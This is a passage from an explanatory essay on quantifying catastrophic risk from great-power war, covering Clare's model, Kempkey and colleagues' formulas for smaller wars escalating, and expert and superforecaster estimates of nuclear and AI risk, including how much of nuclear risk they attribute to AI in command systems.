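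The total risk depends heavily on these guesses. A rough calculation using a 35 per cent chance of war, a 60 per cent chance that the weapons exist and the middle of each range gives a total of about 1.9 per cent. The lowest value in every range gives 0.03 per cent, and the highest gives 5.4 per cent. The middle values also imply a risk of about 0.8 per cent even if no war happens, so preventing every great-power war would remove only about 1.1 of the 1.9 percentage points.

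Clare compared his result with an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put total existential risk over about a century at one in six and attributed a tenth of it to great-power war. Because the total already includes that tenth, Ord's estimate is consistent with treating war as a risk factor that works through other dangers.

AI was only one of the technologies Clare considered. He left out the effects of international tension without a war because he was unsure whether they were even harmful on balance. Tension might speed up both dangerous technologies and defences against them. The model therefore excludes a peacetime AI race that ends in a loss of control, so its small total is no evidence that such a race would be safe.

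Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it probably left out feedback, such as new weapons making rivals more hostile. In the earlier example, if high rivalry in one decade led to an arms build-up that raised the chance of high rivalry in the next from 30 to 60 per cent, the chance of war in the second decade would be 9.0 per cent instead of 7.4. A model that runs only from rivalry to weapons to war would miss this increase.

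One response is to map the connections without estimating probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lays out step-by-step pathways for six kinds of AI risk, including geopolitical risk, and distinguishes simple chains from systems in which small failures feed into one another. Such a map can suggest where to intervene, but a government could not use it to choose between two interventions with similar costs.

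### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Experts also criticised Clare for leaving out smaller states, whose conflicts can grow into great-power wars, as one in the Balkans did in 1914. Kempkey and colleagues, whose work on loss of control in wartime also covers this danger, offer two formulas for it. The first follows individual wars:

rate of smaller wars × share with great powers on opposing sides × share that escalate × (1 − share that leaders then de-escalate).

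The formula from Kempkey and colleagues includes the rate of smaller wars, so it gives the expected number of great-power wars per year that start from smaller ones. They mislabel the result as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one.

They do not put numbers into the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that five smaller wars start each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those escalate dangerously, and leaders defuse 95 per cent of the escalations. That gives 0.005 great-power wars a year, or one every 200 years. If AI-generated disinformation or faster weapons cut the leaders' success rate from 95 to 90 per cent, the risk would double. When crisis management usually works, small changes in its success rate can greatly change the risk of war.

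Kempkey and colleagues take seriously the objection that none of the Cold War's many proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. Under the illustrative numbers, the chance of no great-power war in 45 years is 80 per cent, so this record does not show that the danger was negligible. The record is also less reassuring if the Korean War, which began as a civil war, counts as a great-power war.

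The second formula concerns the general atmosphere that smaller wars create:

effect of smaller wars on stability × normal rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars.

An effect of 1 means that smaller wars do not change the risk of great-power war, while an effect of 1.2 means that they raise it by a fifth. Smaller wars could raise the risk by changing alliances or giving armies a place to test AI weapons. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

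Adding the two results could count some wars twice, because the normal rate of crises in the first formula may already include crises that grow out of smaller wars, which the second formula covers. Kempkey and colleagues recognise that causes affecting several pathways can lead to double counting, while pathways that reinforce each other can make the total too low. They don't try to work out which error is larger, and they estimate only whether each factor is likely to rise or fall, not by how much.

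Their most useful result may be a list of five variables that appear in several pathways:

- the quality of the information that leaders receive
- how little time leaders have to decide
- how threatened the great powers feel
- the spread of AI capabilities to more states and groups
- the erosion of international norms

The time leaders have to decide, for example, also affects the risk in Barrett and colleagues' model. Giving them more time could reduce the danger from both a false missile warning and a clash between proxy forces. Kempkey and colleagues therefore consider variables that appear in many pathways the best places to intervene, other things being equal, though such a variable might still have only a small effect in each pathway.

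### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can account for feedback and other complications without writing a formula for them. The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

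According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The institute later studied nuclear war alone. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

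| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe of any kind by 2100 (2022) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100 (2022) | 6% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2022) | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 (2024) | 25% | 19% |

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. In the nuclear study, the middle half of the experts gave answers from 1 to 18.5 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports even wider disagreement among eight forecasters with excellent records. In March 2022, they estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

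The answers are also sometimes inconsistent between studies. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 a different group of superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045. The second event should be more likely, because it requires far fewer deaths.

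Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary political questions, but it is hard to know whether they are also better at forecasting rare disasters decades away. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts.

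That is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their views on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The newer nuclear study is also becoming dated, because its participants answered in 2024, before New START expired and the United States went to war with Iran.

### Whether the forecasts include wars that AI causes

None of these headline figures gives the probability of a nuclear war that begins with an AI error. The tournament treated nuclear weapons and AI as separate topics, so adding the two probabilities could count such a war twice. The nuclear study sorted catastrophes by which countries were fighting. It also asked about accidental, mistaken and deliberate explosions, but not about what share of them AI might cause.

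Participants estimated the effect of a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and agree not to use high-risk models. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. These figures roughly indicate how much of the nuclear risk they attributed to AI. The true share could be higher, since the policy would not cover India, Pakistan or conventional forces, or lower, since the agreement might reduce the risk mainly by building trust.

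The experts expected less from removing the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The median expert thought this would lower the risk by 10 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 3 per cent. Eight per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, citing slow responses and weaker deterrence. If these forecasts are right, the president's legal authority is a fairly small part of the problem. But the policy would affect only one of nine nuclear-armed states, and the forecasts are weak evidence of how much a leader's judgement matters.

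The median participant would not have changed their forecast on learning that missile submarines had become more detectable, which conflicts with the common fear about AI making nuclear forces easier to find. Many others thought it would matter but disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

The study also tested six policies together, including the ones on AI and sole authority. If the policies worked independently, the experts' median answers for each one would imply a combined reduction of about 65 per cent. The experts expected only 50 per cent, perhaps because several of the policies would prevent the same wars. The superforecasters' separate answers imply 36 per cent, but they expected 42. Multiplying medians is inexact, so these differences are only suggestive.

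### Causes and warning signs

Williams and colleagues asked participants to consider only what a policy would cause, but for an event such as an invasion of Taiwan, they asked for the probability of nuclear catastrophe if participants knew that the event would happen. The answer about an event can also reflect what it is evidence of, just as an AI catastrophe in the earlier example was evidence that rivalry was high.

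Experts' median estimates were that China had a 25 per cent chance of invading Taiwan by 2030 and that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Together, these estimates put more than half of the total risk in futures where China invades. Yet the experts thought that if a catastrophe occurred, there was only about a 10 to 15 per cent chance that a conflict between China and the United States would be the main cause. Part of the gap may come from combining different people's answers, but the experts may also have seen an invasion as a sign that other nuclear wars were more likely too.

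The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) deals more directly with the link between AI and nuclear war. It describes a partnership with the forecasting website Metaculus, whose professional forecasters estimate how likely various agreements between nuclear powers are to succeed. The project concerns the use of AI in nuclear command, which it treats as a question for both diplomats and AI safety researchers.

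Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* estimated the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, and thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely way for the conflict to turn nuclear. AI in warning systems could directly affect that route. But superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear study thought a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 was five times as likely as one launched by a country that mistakenly believed it was under attack. Experts rated the two about equally likely.

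### Why people who fear one danger tend to fear the others

Participants in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This is a correlation between people's opinions, not between the events, but a real shared cause could explain it. In the invented example, two forecasters who differed only about the chance of high rivalry would disagree about both dangers. One who put that chance at 60 per cent would estimate the risk of war at 12.8 per cent and of an AI catastrophe at 6.8 per cent. One who put it at 10 per cent would estimate 3.8 per cent and 2.8 per cent.

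People also differ in how they use small numbers. One commenter on the announcement cited a public survey in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. Someone who writes 1 per cent for anything that seems unlikely would give high answers for every danger. Such errors grow when risks are combined, so a forecaster who triples every small probability would make the chance of two independent catastrophes both happening nine times too high.

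The choice of participants may matter too. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes threats to humanity's survival especially seriously. Another commenter suggested that experts who volunteer for months of argument about the end of the world are unusually open to alarming ideas. Nobody has tested this, and volunteers could also have the opposite bias.

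The months of debate did little to bring the two sides closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when they won't soon find out whether they were right. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were. The people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but that skill doesn't guarantee that their risk estimates are accurate.

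A survey could help distinguish between these explanations by including a danger with no political cause, such as an asteroid impact. If the people who feared AI and nuclear war also gave unusually high estimates for asteroids, temperament or the way they use small numbers would probably be part of the reason. The survey could also ask everyone to estimate the risks of war and an AI catastrophe twice, first assuming high rivalry and then low rivalry. If the same people still gave the highest estimates for both dangers, disagreement about rivalry could not be the whole explanation.
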